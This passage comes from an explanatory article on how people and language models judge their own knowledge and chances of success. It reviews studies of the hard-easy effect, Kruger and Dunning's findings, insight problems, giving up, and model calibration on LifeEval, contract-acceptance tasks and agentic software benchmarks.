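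The researcher has sorted the questions into hard and easy using information that the person answering them didn't have. The hard-easy effect is therefore evidence that people distinguish imperfectly between hard and easy questions, but it can occur without vanity, carelessness or a general habit of high confidence.

It also makes average overconfidence depend on who chose the questions. A psychologist who picks tricky trivia questions will find more overconfidence than one who draws questions at random from a familiar subject, and studies that draw questions at random do find less. This noise can't explain overconfidence that remains on a balanced set of questions, because the errors in the example cancel out.

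### Are the unskilled unaware of it?

Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999) is about which people are overconfident. In four studies, they tested students on logic, grammar and appreciation of humour and asked how they ranked against others. On average, the lowest-scoring quarter were at the 12th percentile, meaning they beat about 12% of the group, but they put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people often need the same skill to notice a mistake as to avoid it. A student who doesn't know a grammar rule will break it and see nothing wrong when he rereads the sentence.

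Low scorers in these studies rate themselves below high scorers, but the gap in self-ratings is much smaller than the gap in scores. The studies therefore do not support the popular claim that the least able people are the most confident.

Critics say two simpler facts can produce this pattern. People tend to rate themselves above average, and their ratings are only loosely related to their performance. Suppose students place themselves at the 65th percentile on average, and students who are 10 percentiles apart place themselves only 2 apart. Then those at the 12th percentile will place themselves at about the 57th, which is 45 points too high, and those at the 88th will place themselves at about the 73rd, which is only 15 points too low. All the students in this example have an equally vague idea of their rank, so the unskilled are not especially blind to theirs. The example illustrates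 regression to the mean, in which people who are extreme on one measure tend to be less extreme on another that is loosely related to it. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) made this argument using simulated data on measured and self-rated intelligence.

The example also suggests a test. On a hard task, where people tend to rank themselves low, the average self-placement might be the 35th percentile. With everything else unchanged, the worst performers would misjudge their rank by only 15 percentile points and the best by 45. Kruger and Dunning's explanation doesn't by itself predict that the most skilled people would be the furthest off.

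Defenders of Kruger and Dunning reasonably reply that "regression" only renames the problem, because something must explain why people's self-ratings are so loosely related to their performance. They also note that low scorers overestimate how many questions they got right, which involves no comparison with other people. That effect is smaller, and expectations could explain it. Someone who got four of ten questions right may be sure that she got two right and five wrong, and have no idea about the other three. If she expects to do well, she may count all three as right and estimate a score of five.

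Other tests have tried to measure the missing ability directly. Training in logic made people's self-assessments more accurate, as Kruger and Dunning would predict. Paying people for accurate self-assessments made little difference, so low scorers probably aren't just trying to look good. McIntosh and colleagues (2019) found some evidence that poor performers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but it was unclear whether the difference was large enough to explain the effect. In a 2022 paper, they concluded that unskilled people have less information about their performance but use it as well as skilled people do.

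That conclusion supports the part of the original claim that says people who lack a skill have less to go on when judging their work. It counts against the idea that they also have a separate defect in judging themselves. The finding that low scorers overestimate themselves has held up, but regression to the mean and a general tendency towards high self-ratings probably explain much of the overestimate.

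### Eleven models on easy and hard questions

Language models also show the hard-easy effect, as Michael and colleagues found in the study where 11 models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They preregistered the study, which means that they committed themselves to a plan of analysis in advance. Averaging the published results of the models on each of five tests shows how little their confidence depended on difficulty:

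| Test | Mean confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Science trivia | 91% | 96% |
| Reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 82% | 94% |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| Logic puzzles from the LSAT, a US law school entrance exam | 84% | 59% |
| Judging ready-made answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% |

On the four tests where the models chose their own answers, accuracy varied by 37 points and confidence by only 10. In the last test, each model was told that the answer was one it had given earlier and asked how likely the answer was to be right. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 gave its answers a 96% chance of being right.

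The average for the logic puzzles combines two very different groups of models. Four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, solved at least 95% of the puzzles. The other seven were overconfident, solving between 29% and 45% with mean confidence between 64% and 90%. GPT-4o, for example, solved 36% with 86% confidence. In contrast, o3 was underconfident, solving 97% with 82% confidence.

### LifeEval

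Since these tests differ in subject as well as difficulty, Michael and colleagues wrote another, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. In a typical question, the model estimates the age at which an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die, then gives the probability that its estimate is within 5 years of the truth. Other questions vary the person's sex, the age already reached, or the permitted error (1, 5, 10 or 20 years).

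With most questions, a researcher sees only whether an answer was right, so checking a stated 70% takes many answers. Here the true probability for each answer comes from US life tables, which give the chance of dying at every age:

probability of being within r years of a guess g = Σ S(i) × q(i), summed over the ages i from g − r to g + r

S(i) is the chance that someone of the stated age lives to age i, and q(i) is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age.

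The models showed the hard-easy effect again. When the estimate had to be within 1 year, the models' average stated chance of success was 34.2%, but their actual success rate was 9.6%. When it could be off by 20 years, the stated chance was 80.5% and the actual rate was 92.0%.

Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise, as in the example of the 100 questions, but noise about difficulty seems a less natural explanation here. The woman in the example couldn't tell which questions were hard, whereas the words "within 1 year" make it clear that the target is small, and the model still doesn't lower its confidence enough. It may lack information about how widely ages at death vary, or its confidence may stay close to a number that people often give.

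The five models that Michael and colleagues class as reasoning models did much better than the six they class as chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence rose with difficulty. A model whose confidence adjusted fully to difficulty would score 0, and one whose confidence didn't change with difficulty would score about 1. Reasoning models averaged 0.17 and chat models 0.73, with Claude Haiku 3 at 0.996. Reasoning models weren't overconfident on average: their stated confidence averaged 53.5%, and the true probability averaged 54.2%.

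Some models may have done well by remembering the life tables. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to search each model's reasoning for specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of them in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of those from o3, and only one of 751 from Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude Sonnet 3.7 still scored 0.18 for sensitivity to difficulty, so a model can apparently do well without quoting the tables. The hard-easy effect also remained among answers with no sign of memorized values.

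It is less clear that reasoning itself made the difference. Several of the chat models were older or smaller, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which counts as a chat model in the study, scored 0.19, about the same as the reasoning models.

The study has other limits. Michael and colleagues departed from their preregistered plan by using the true probabilities to score LifeEval. They kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable format, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. They also dropped 54 answers in which a model had said something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", although those could have been some of its better self-assessments. All the questions were in English. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models, and the contrast between the two groups gives reason to expect newer reasoning models to adjust better to difficulty.

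### People and chatbots on the same tasks

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots the same tasks. In one experiment, 502 people predicted the results of American football games. In another, 106 people predicted the winners of nine Oscars the day before the ceremony. In a third, 164 people tried to identify what 20 quick sketches showed. Everyone rated their confidence in each answer and afterwards estimated how many they had got right or would get right.

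The chatbots were 2023 and 2024 versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini. The average miss in the table is the absolute difference between the estimated and actual number of right answers, given in percentage points for football.

| Task | Measure | People | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | Average miss | 15.7 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| | AUROC | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
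| Oscars (out of 9) | Average miss | 1.66 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| | AUROC | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Sketches (out of 20) | Average miss | 2.36 | 3.67 | 13.47 |
| | AUROC | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Neither people nor the chatbots were consistently better. ChatGPT was better calibrated than people on football, Gemini was better calibrated than people on the Oscars, and people were better calibrated than both chatbots on the sketches. The only clear difference in discrimination was ChatGPT's advantage on the Oscars. This comparison of discrimination uses AUROCs that pool the answers of all participants. When Cash and colleagues computed the AUROC for each participant separately and averaged the results, people did slightly better than ChatGPT on the sketches (0.83 against 0.77).

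ChatGPT's good calibration on football is less impressive than it looks. Each week it estimated that it would get about 67% of the games right. With about 15 games a week, someone who always said 67% and had a 67% chance on each game would still be off by about 10 percentage points on average through luck alone. ChatGPT's average error was about the same. But like reasoner A, who gave every answer the same confidence, it did little to separate the predictions that were likely to fail from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.55.

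The Oscars result is also weaker than the number of predictions suggests. ChatGPT predicted the same nine awards 15 times, so a few surprises at the ceremony could have changed its score a lot.

### Estimates before and after the attempt

In the sketching experiment, people and chatbots first tried to recognize five practice sketches and saw the right answers. They then predicted how many of the next 20 they would recognize, tried them without feedback, and estimated how many they had got right.

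| | Recognized | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

People's estimates improved after the task, but both chatbots' estimates got worse. ChatGPT's prediction before the task was more accurate than people's, but its average error then rose from 1.5 sketches to 3.7. Gemini recognized almost none of the sketches, yet its confidence increased after the task.

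Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a summary of the research for the public, reports that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations. It gives Cash's example of people who predict 18 right answers, get 15, and afterwards estimate about 16. The correction was smaller in the sketching experiment, where people's average miss fell by a fifth, from 2.95 sketches to 2.36.

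Cash and colleagues think that people learn from the experience of doing a task, such as the feeling of struggling to recognize a drawing, and that chatbots lack such feelings. But ChatGPT's confidence in each guess distinguished right guesses from wrong ones nearly as well as people's did. It evidently had some information about which guesses were wrong, so its poor estimate of how many it got right may have come from failing to use that information.

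Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, also found that models judged their own performance less accurately after answering, at least on hard questions. They tested three models from 2024 on sets of ten multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. In one version, the model answered the questions and estimated how many it had got right. In the other, it first estimated how many it could answer, then answered them in response to a separate prompt. The table gives the expected calibration error, in percentage points, for one hard subject and one easy one.

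| Model | Questions | Estimated with answers | Estimated without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Expert chemistry | 30.6 | 16.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Expert chemistry | 52.8 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | Expert chemistry | 47.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | College biology | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | College biology | 7.9 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | College biology | 5.0 | 17.1 |

Separating the estimate from the answers improved all three models' estimates on chemistry, where they got less than 40% of the questions right. On biology, where they got about 90% right, it made Claude's and Llama's estimates worse. Those two models seem to have become less confident about everything, which corrects overconfidence on hard questions but causes underconfidence on easy ones. Only GPT-4o's estimates became clearly more sensitive to difficulty.

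Xu and colleagues conclude that models adjust their confidence to difficulty less than people do. Their figures for people come from Moore and Healy's students, whose average estimates of their scores fell by 7.1 points between the easy and hard quizzes, while their actual scores fell by 8.2. But the students answered different questions from the models. Their quizzes were written to be extremely easy or extremely hard, which made the difficulty levels easy to tell apart. For example, one question asked for the capital of the United States and another for its best-selling album. A fair comparison would require people to take the same science tests as the models.

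Xu and colleagues also asked the models to estimate their scores while playing a role. Models were more confident as an "expert" than as a "layman", although their accuracy was about the same. Confidence also varied with the character's race, sex and age; for example, it was lower for women. Xu and colleagues describe some of these results as overplacement, but the models were pretending to be another person, not comparing themselves with one as Moore and Healy's students did. The results are better evidence that a model's stated confidence can follow a stereotype about who is speaking.

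## How people judge whether a problem can be solved

Theories of the feeling of knowing disagree about whether people can detect an answer stored in memory, but if someone has never solved a problem, she has no stored answer to detect. The librarian never learned the product of 37 and 43, so even the monitor that Hart proposed would have nothing to detect. She can still be confident of getting it, because she remembers how to multiply. With a riddle, she may not have a method either. Infants deciding whether to reach for a toy could feel how steadily they were sitting, but someone judging whether she can solve a riddle has to go by how it looks, how she did on similar ones and how the work is going.

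### Getting warmer

In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) compared school algebra with insight problems, which are puzzles that people seem to solve suddenly. One algebra problem was to factor x² + 6x + 9. In one of the puzzles, water lilies double in area every day and take 60 days to cover a lake, and the task was to find the day on which they cover half of it. Calculating forwards from the first day is laborious, but the answer, day 59, is obvious to anyone who thinks of starting from the last day.

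Students had up to four minutes for each problem. Every 15 seconds, they marked how close they felt to the solution on a line from cold to hot. In the last minute before a correct answer, these "warmth" ratings rose gradually for algebra but hardly rose for the insight problems until the answer came.

The difference had many exceptions. Metcalfe and Wiebe ranked each student's solved problems by how much the ratings had risen, and used gamma to test whether the algebra problems ranked higher. Gamma averaged 0.32 or 0.35, depending on how they measured the rise, so in about two-thirds of the pairs of one algebra problem and one insight problem, the algebra problem had the larger rise. In another experiment that used multi-step logic puzzles instead of algebra, gamma was only about 0.25.

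An earlier study by Metcalfe suggests that feeling increasingly close to a solution can even be a bad sign. People rated their closeness to a solution on a ten-point scale while they worked on insight problems and anagrams. On 78% of the problems they solved, the rating rose by no more than one point before the solution came. Before a wrong answer, the rating tended to climb more steadily.

Metcalfe and Wiebe admitted that they had no good definition of an insight problem and had mostly used problems that earlier researchers had given that label. They proposed to define insight by the sudden jump in warmth. A later experiment is hard to reconcile with that definition. In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016), 51 people watched 32 short videos of magic tricks, tried to work out how each was done, and said whether the solution had come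 to them by insight. The insight solutions were more often right and people were more confident in them, but their warmth ratings were no different from those for other solutions.

### Predictions before starting

Before they began, the students in the algebra experiment ranked five problems of each kind by how likely they thought they were to solve them, and gave a probability for each. Metcalfe and Wiebe had already removed any problem that a student could answer at once. The researchers also ranked the problems by how many students solved them, to see whether this ranking predicted a student's results better than the student's own judgments did.

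| | Algebra | Insight problems |
|---|---|---|
| Share students expected to solve | 73% | 59% |
| Share they solved | 55% | 34% |
| Gamma for the student's own ranking | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Gamma for the ranking by group results | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The students were overconfident about both the algebra and the insight problems. In pairs of one solved and one unsolved algebra problem, they ranked the solved one as more solvable about 70% of the time. For insight problems the figure was 54%, which is not reliably better than guessing. Ranking the insight problems by the group's results put about 88% of pairs in the right order, so the problems did differ in difficulty, but the students couldn't tell by looking at them.

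Algebra may have been easier to predict because some of the problems, such as finding the square root of −121 or the cosine of an angle, were close to memory tests. A student who remembers what a cosine is knows most of what she needs, so she can judge whether she will solve the problem by whether she remembers the method. The water lilies problem has no similar term or method to recognize.

These figures come from 48 of the 73 students. Gamma can't be computed for someone who solved all or none of the problems of one kind, so the analysis left out students who found either kind too hard or the algebra too easy. Each student's gamma is also a rough estimate, because there were only five problems of each kind.

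### Three words with a hidden link

People are better at judging whether a problem can be solved when the solution is a single familiar word. In a task that Bowers and colleagues introduced in 1990, people see three words and judge whether a fourth word links them. *Deep*, *salt* and *foam* form a coherent triad because *sea* links them, while *dream*, *ball* and *book* have no common link. Calling a triad coherent amounts to judging that the problem has a solution, without having to find it.

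Remmers, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Intuitive Judgments in Depression and the Role of Processing Fluency*, used a fast version of the task. A participant sees *deep*, *salt*, *foam* for a second and a half, then has two seconds to press a key for "coherent" or "incoherent" and eight seconds to type the linking word. If she types *sea*, the researchers discard the trial, because she may have found the word before she judged. If she pressed "coherent" but can't name the word, she has correctly judged that a solution exists.

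When 35 healthy participants could not solve a triad, they called it coherent 47% of the time if it was coherent and 28% of the time if it was not. Someone guessing would say "coherent" equally often for both kinds. With equal numbers of each kind, 59.5% of the participants' judgements would be right, against 50% by chance. The AUROC for these yes-or-no judgements is also 0.595. Thirty-five patients with depression did about equally well.

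*On the speed of intuition* (Bolte and Goschke, 2005) tested how fast people can do this. Participants had to respond at a signal, which came as little as 1.5 seconds after the words and left them little time to try out possible answers. They still did better than chance on triads they had not solved. A small brain-imaging study, *Intuitive decision making as a gradual process*, counted a triad as unsolved only if participants also failed to complete the linking word from its beginning. Even with this stricter test, they recognized unsolved coherent triads more often than chance.

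### Ease of processing

One explanation is that people judge by how easily they read the words. *Deep*, *salt* and *foam* are all weakly associated with *sea*, which makes them quicker to read together. This ease feels slightly pleasant, and people take the feeling as a sign that the words belong together. Remmers and colleagues support this explanation with findings that people read coherent triads faster and like them more. Just reading them activates the muscle used for smiling and relaxes the one used for frowning. In earlier experiments, people were also more likely to call a triad coherent when it contrasted more strongly with its background, whether or not it was coherent.

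Remmers and colleagues preregistered a test of that last effect and found that clearer print made no reliable difference, either in the patients or in the two groups together. With 70 participants, the study could have missed a small effect. The patients did call more triads coherent when the words were positive than when they were negative, which fits the part of the explanation about pleasant feelings.

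Ease that comes from meaning may also have different effects from ease that comes from appearance. In *Semantic versus perceptual priming*, Sweklej and Balas (2024) asked people to find which of four words didn't belong. First showing them the word that linked the other three made them more accurate and more confident. A prime that only made the words easier to perceive made them more confident but not reliably more accurate.

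The triads fall between remembering and solving. The participant already has *sea* in memory, along with its links to the three clues, and only has to sense that some word connects them. That is closer to a feeling of knowing than to judging whether one could design a bridge. The experiments are good evidence that people can sense an association before they can name it, but weak evidence that they can sense whether problems in general are solvable.

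Ease can mislead people about other problems. *Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) describes experiments in which people judged pronounceable anagrams, such as HIWEN for *whine*, to be easier than unpronounceable ones, such as HNWEI, although the pronounceable ones are harder to solve. In another experiment, people judged whether a solution shown just after a problem was correct. They accepted it more often if it appeared after 50 milliseconds than after 150 or 300, whether or not it was right. Familiar subject matter also raises people's confidence in their logical reasoning, even when it makes the reasoning worse, much as familiar questions strengthen the feeling of knowing.

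Ease isn't always a bad guide. Problems that bring two conflicting answers to mind really are harder, and people are less confident about them.

### From first impression to final answer

Ackerman and Thompson extended Nelson and Narens's scheme of monitoring and control from memory to reasoning, and called the result meta-reasoning. In their account, a person working on a problem makes a series of judgements, each of which can change what she does next. Their example is an engineer who has to design a bridge.

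She begins with an initial judgement of solvability. She has designed similar bridges, so she expects to succeed and starts work. If she had been less confident, she might have declined the job or asked for help. Ackerman and Thompson define this judgement as the probability that the problem is solvable "either by one's self or by anyone", so it can be about whether she can solve the problem or whether it can be solved at all.

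A first design then comes to mind, along with a feeling of how right it is. Researchers study this feeling by having people give the first answer they think of, rate how right it feels, and then reconsider. In a common example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people are asked what the ball costs. Most people say 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. When the first answer feels right, people spend little time reconsidering and seldom change it. Since answers that come quickly feel right whether or not they are, people can stop at 10 cents even though they could have worked out the right answer.

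The engineer's first design feels only moderately right, so she keeps going. People's confidence usually rises as they work. According to Ackerman's diminishing criterion model, they also become willing to stop at a lower level of confidence as time passes. Someone might insist on being 80% sure in the first few seconds but settle for 40% after a minute. In experiments where people rated their confidence every few seconds, those who had worked for a long time gave answers they were as little as 20% sure of, even when they could have answered "I don't know".

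Someone who hands in a poor answer after long work may well know that it is poor. If she knew this and should have abstained, her mistake was in control, the decision to submit the answer.

The engineer's second design is better, but she realizes it exceeds the budget. She has a strong feeling of error and calls a colleague, who helps her find other materials. In experiments, such feelings were stronger after wrong answers than after right ones. But the participants had no chance to correct their answers, so it isn't clear that the feeling makes people revise.

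If she had failed after several days, she would have had to make a final judgement of solvability, deciding whether another engineer could meet all the clients' demands or the clients would have to drop one. Like the librarian after a failed search, she might have struggled to tell.

There is more evidence for the middle of this sequence than for its beginning or end. Ackerman and Thompson wrote in 2017 that research on judgements of solvability was still at an early stage, and that little was known about what makes people give up, partly because many experiments don't let them.

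### Does the first judgement predict success?

Lauterman and Ackerman (2019) tested the initial judgement with Raven's matrices, puzzles in which one works out the rules behind a grid of shapes and chooses the missing piece. They made unsolvable versions by moving elements so that the rules no longer held. Participants looked at each matrix for four seconds and judged whether it was solvable. Later they tried to solve the matrices with no time limit.

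People's first judgements predicted how long they worked, whether they still thought the matrix solvable afterwards, and how confident they were in their final answers. These measure effort and belief, which a wrong first impression could influence as much as a right one. The first judgements depended partly on how hard the original matrix had been, which had nothing to do with whether the altered version had a solution.

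In some of the few other studies, people were more likely to solve the problems they had first judged solvable, but in others they were not. The results for effort are also mixed.

Even a positive result can be hard to interpret, because judging a problem solvable may make a person more likely to solve it. Suppose a woman faces two equally hard puzzles and, for no good reason, thinks that only the first is solvable. If she spends ten minutes on the first and one on the second, she is more likely to solve the first, and her judgement will look accurate although she couldn't tell the puzzles apart. Giving people the same time for every problem reduces this effect. Metcalfe and Wiebe's students had a four-minute limit on each problem, and their predictions for insight problems were almost useless.

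### When people give up

Payne and Duggan (2011), in *Giving up problem solving*, used water-jar problems to study giving up. In these problems, people pour water between jars until each holds a required amount. For example, jars that can hold 3, 5 and 9 litres start with 0, 2 and 9 litres and must end with 0, 3 and 8. One solution is to empty the second jar into the first, fill the first from the third, and pour the first into the second. The problems in the study had no solution, but Payne and Duggan had told participants truthfully how likely a problem was to be solvable. People worked longer when that probability was higher, and when the problem allowed more distinct arrangements of the water.

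Both effects make sense. Suppose that a problem is solvable with probability p, that a solution is equally likely to turn up anywhere in the search, and that someone has covered a share f of the arrangements without finding it. By Bayes's rule:

probability that it is solvable = p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + 1 − p)

If p is 0.5 and she has covered half of the arrangements, the probability has fallen to 0.33. If p is 0.8, the probability has fallen only to 0.67, so she has more reason to go on. The size of the problem matters because it changes f. With p at 0.5, checking 10 arrangements out of 20 lowers the probability to 0.33, but checking 10 out of 100 lowers it only to 0.47. A larger problem also takes longer to finish, which is a reason to quit sooner. Payne and Duggan concluded that people weigh the chance of success against the cost. Their result shows that people respond to the right factors,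 but not that they stop at the right time.

An experiment from August 2026 suggests that students often don't. In *Individual Differences in Learning and Cessation Predict Academic Performance*, Macchione and Coldren (2026) gave 183 students three problems in which they repeatedly chose between two figures and learned after each choice whether it was correct. The students had to find the one feature that was always rewarded, but the third problem had no such feature and its feedback was random. A reminder on every screen told them they could quit the problem, which otherwise ended after at most 64 choices.

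On that problem, the students' error rates levelled off after a median of 9 choices, but they then made a median of 47 more. Most never quit. The same laboratory had found this in an earlier study. A student who remembered every choice could have noticed fairly early that no single feature fitted the feedback.

The students had some reason to keep trying. The unsolvable problem came after two solvable ones, so they could expect another, and Payne and Duggan's results suggest that such an expectation prolongs the search. Making one more choice also took only a key press. The point at which performance "levelled off" depends on a cut-off that Macchione and Coldren chose. With a stricter cut-off, that point came considerably later on the solvable problem. The result is good evidence that people keep trying long after they have stopped improving, but it can't show whether they failed to notice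 (monitoring) or noticed and carried on (control).

Macchione and Coldren describe a theory in which learners continue while they seem to be improving quickly and stop when they reach a plateau. This rule could work well for algebra, where people feel themselves getting closer to the solution. But on insight problems, people often don't feel any closer until they find the solution, so someone who followed the rule would often give up on problems they were about to solve.

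Macchione and Coldren cite a study in which students who could decide when to stop studying a text often stopped too soon and remembered less than those who went on. On reasoning tests, however, people seem reluctant to give up. *I Choose to Opt-Out of Answering* reports that they seldom skip questions when allowed to, and suggests that heavier penalties for wrong answers would make them skip more.

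It isn't clear that better students quit sooner. In the 2026 experiment, students had higher scores on the ACT, a US college entrance exam, if they persisted longer on the unsolvable problem, but also if they stopped sooner after mastering the first problem. Together, the measures of learning and stopping accounted for only 13% of the variation in ACT scores. Macchione and Coldren cite a study with a different kind of test, in which people who declined to answer more often had better academic results.

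## How models predict whether they will succeed at a task

A language model asked to write a program, like a person facing a new problem, has no stored answer to look up. P(IK) was an estimate about a single question, but researchers have since asked models for similar estimates about whole tasks, some of which take dozens of steps.

### Predictions on 1,140 coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments on how models predict their own success. In the first, they showed models 1,140 short Python tasks and asked the models to estimate their chance of solving each one in a single attempt. They told the models not to solve the task yet and warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake. Each model then wrote the program for each task in a separate conversation.

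Barkan and colleagues compared three families of models (Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude) and found that every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve. They ranked the models in each family by their average score on four tests of general ability. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each increase in ability, and AUROC seemed to rise. Among the Llama and GPT models, neither changed consistently with ability. Most of the Claude models had lower AUROCs than several of the Llama and GPT models, so they had more room to improve.

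Most models were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would succeed at from tasks they would fail. Barkan and colleagues describe the models' AUROCs as comparable to the 0.55 to 0.76 that Cash and colleagues found for chatbots.

### Solving the task while estimating

Reasoning models make this kind of experiment difficult because they can solve the whole task in their hidden reasoning before giving an estimate, as they can in AwarenessBench.

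Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off in the models that had it, such as GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so that their estimates would be real predictions. This also took away the models' usual way of solving hard problems. The question didn't mention this restriction, so a model that estimated its chances as if it could reason before writing the program would look overconfident. That can't be the main explanation for the overconfidence, because models that never had hidden reasoning were overconfident too.

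Another solution is to use tasks that require a model to read files, run programs and react to the results, so that it can't finish them just by thinking. Barkan and colleagues did this in their third experiment.

### Nine contracts in a row

The second experiment tested whether models learn from their failures. A model played a contractor who received nine contract offers, one after another. Each contract was a Python task that paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one. The model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result. All earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in the conversation.

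Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks in a sequence of nine, with slight changes for two newer models. Half of the tasks were therefore solvable, and always accepting or always declining contracts would earn nothing on average. A model that perfectly predicted its success would earn $0.50 per contract.

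The models differed in how much they learned. GPT 4.1's estimates hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less confident and much more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, the right number, and its profit had risen. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more by the end, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. On the ninth contract, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time, although the instructions told them to take earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence.

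Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting better at telling the two kinds of task apart, since its AUROC did not improve. Its profit depended on how many tasks of each kind it accepted:

expected profit per contract = ½ × share of solvable tasks accepted − ½ × share of unsolvable tasks accepted

A model that accepts every contract earns $0.50 − $0.50 = $0 per contract. If it becomes more selective and accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it earns $0.20 per contract. Its estimates may still rank the tasks exactly as before, since it could have become more selective just by raising the level of confidence at which it accepts or by lowering all its estimates.

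The experiment probably made discrimination easier than usual, because it left out the tasks that some models solved and others failed. It also gave cautious models less to learn from, since a model never found out whether it would have solved a task it declined.

### Rational choices based on wrong estimates

A model can choose sensibly given its estimates and still lose money. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the model solves the task and loses it $1 if not. The model estimates that it has a 75% chance of solving a certain kind of task, but it solves only 40% of them. It accepts because it expects to gain 0.75 − 0.25 = $0.50 per contract, but on average it loses 0.60 − 0.40 = $0.20. The fault is in monitoring, so a better decision rule would help only if it corrected the estimates.

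Barkan and colleagues tested whether the models' choices were rational in this sense. They first checked whether each model accepted contracts when its stated confidence was above a threshold and declined them when it was below, allowing a different threshold for each amount of money the model had. The best-fitting thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

They then used the thresholds to work out how much each model valued money. At the threshold p, a rational agent with w dollars is indifferent between accepting and declining, so if u is the value it places on an amount of money:

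p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

This can be rearranged as:

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p) / p) × (u(w) − u(w − 1))

An agent with a threshold of 50% values the next dollar as much as the last one, while an agent with a threshold of 60% values it only two-thirds as much and is therefore risk averse. All the models were risk averse. This helps explain how Sonnet 3.5 came to decline half the contracts while still overestimating its chances, since its threshold was high enough that a small drop in confidence put many tasks below it.

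Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models were approximately rational, citing as evidence that every model's u rose with wealth. But the equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0 and 1. The real evidence is how consistently the models kept to their thresholds, though it has two weaknesses. If a model accepts almost everything, a very low threshold will match almost all its decisions. The models also gave their estimate and decision in the same short reply, so some of the agreement may come from writing a "yes" or "no" that fits the number just before it.

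### Estimates during long software tasks

In the third experiment, ten models worked as agents on 499 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-Bench Verified. An agent works in steps, running a command or program and reading the result before choosing the next step. Each model could make up to 70 of these tool calls per task. After each call, it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its solution.

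Most models' estimates did not improve as the models became familiar with a task, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Final estimates distinguished successes from failures significantly better than first estimates in four of the ten models, all of them from OpenAI.

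The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the tasks and then fell below where it started. These models quickly became confident on tasks they would solve, which raised AUROC at first. Their confidence on tasks they would fail rose more slowly but kept rising, which made the two groups harder to tell apart. AUROC recovered for several of these models when they were asked to reflect on the finished solution.

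Four of the ten models ran with reasoning on. They predicted their own success no better than the others, and some did worse. Reasoning models did have an advantage on LifeEval, perhaps because a model can calculate someone's chance of dying near a given age but has no formula for its own chance of fixing a program.

### Before, during and after a harder task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, which have also since had successors, on harder software problems. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where solutions change 107 lines of code on average. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy estimated the first copy's chance of success.

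When estimating before the attempt, the second copy could read the code but couldn't run or change anything. When estimating afterwards, it saw the proposed solution. In another version, Kaddour and colleagues told it to look for bugs in the solution before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
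| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the attempt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were slightly better at distinguishing success from failure before the attempt than after it, although they had less information beforehand. One task was to add a new setting for dark mode to a web browser. Before the attempt, the model estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not know the exact name of the setting. After seeing a plausible solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a tidy-looking solution distracts the model from what is hard about the task.

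The difference may be due to chance, but the overconfidence is much better established. With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC before the attempt runs from 0.50 to 0.75, and none of the differences between AUROC before and after the attempt is statistically significant.

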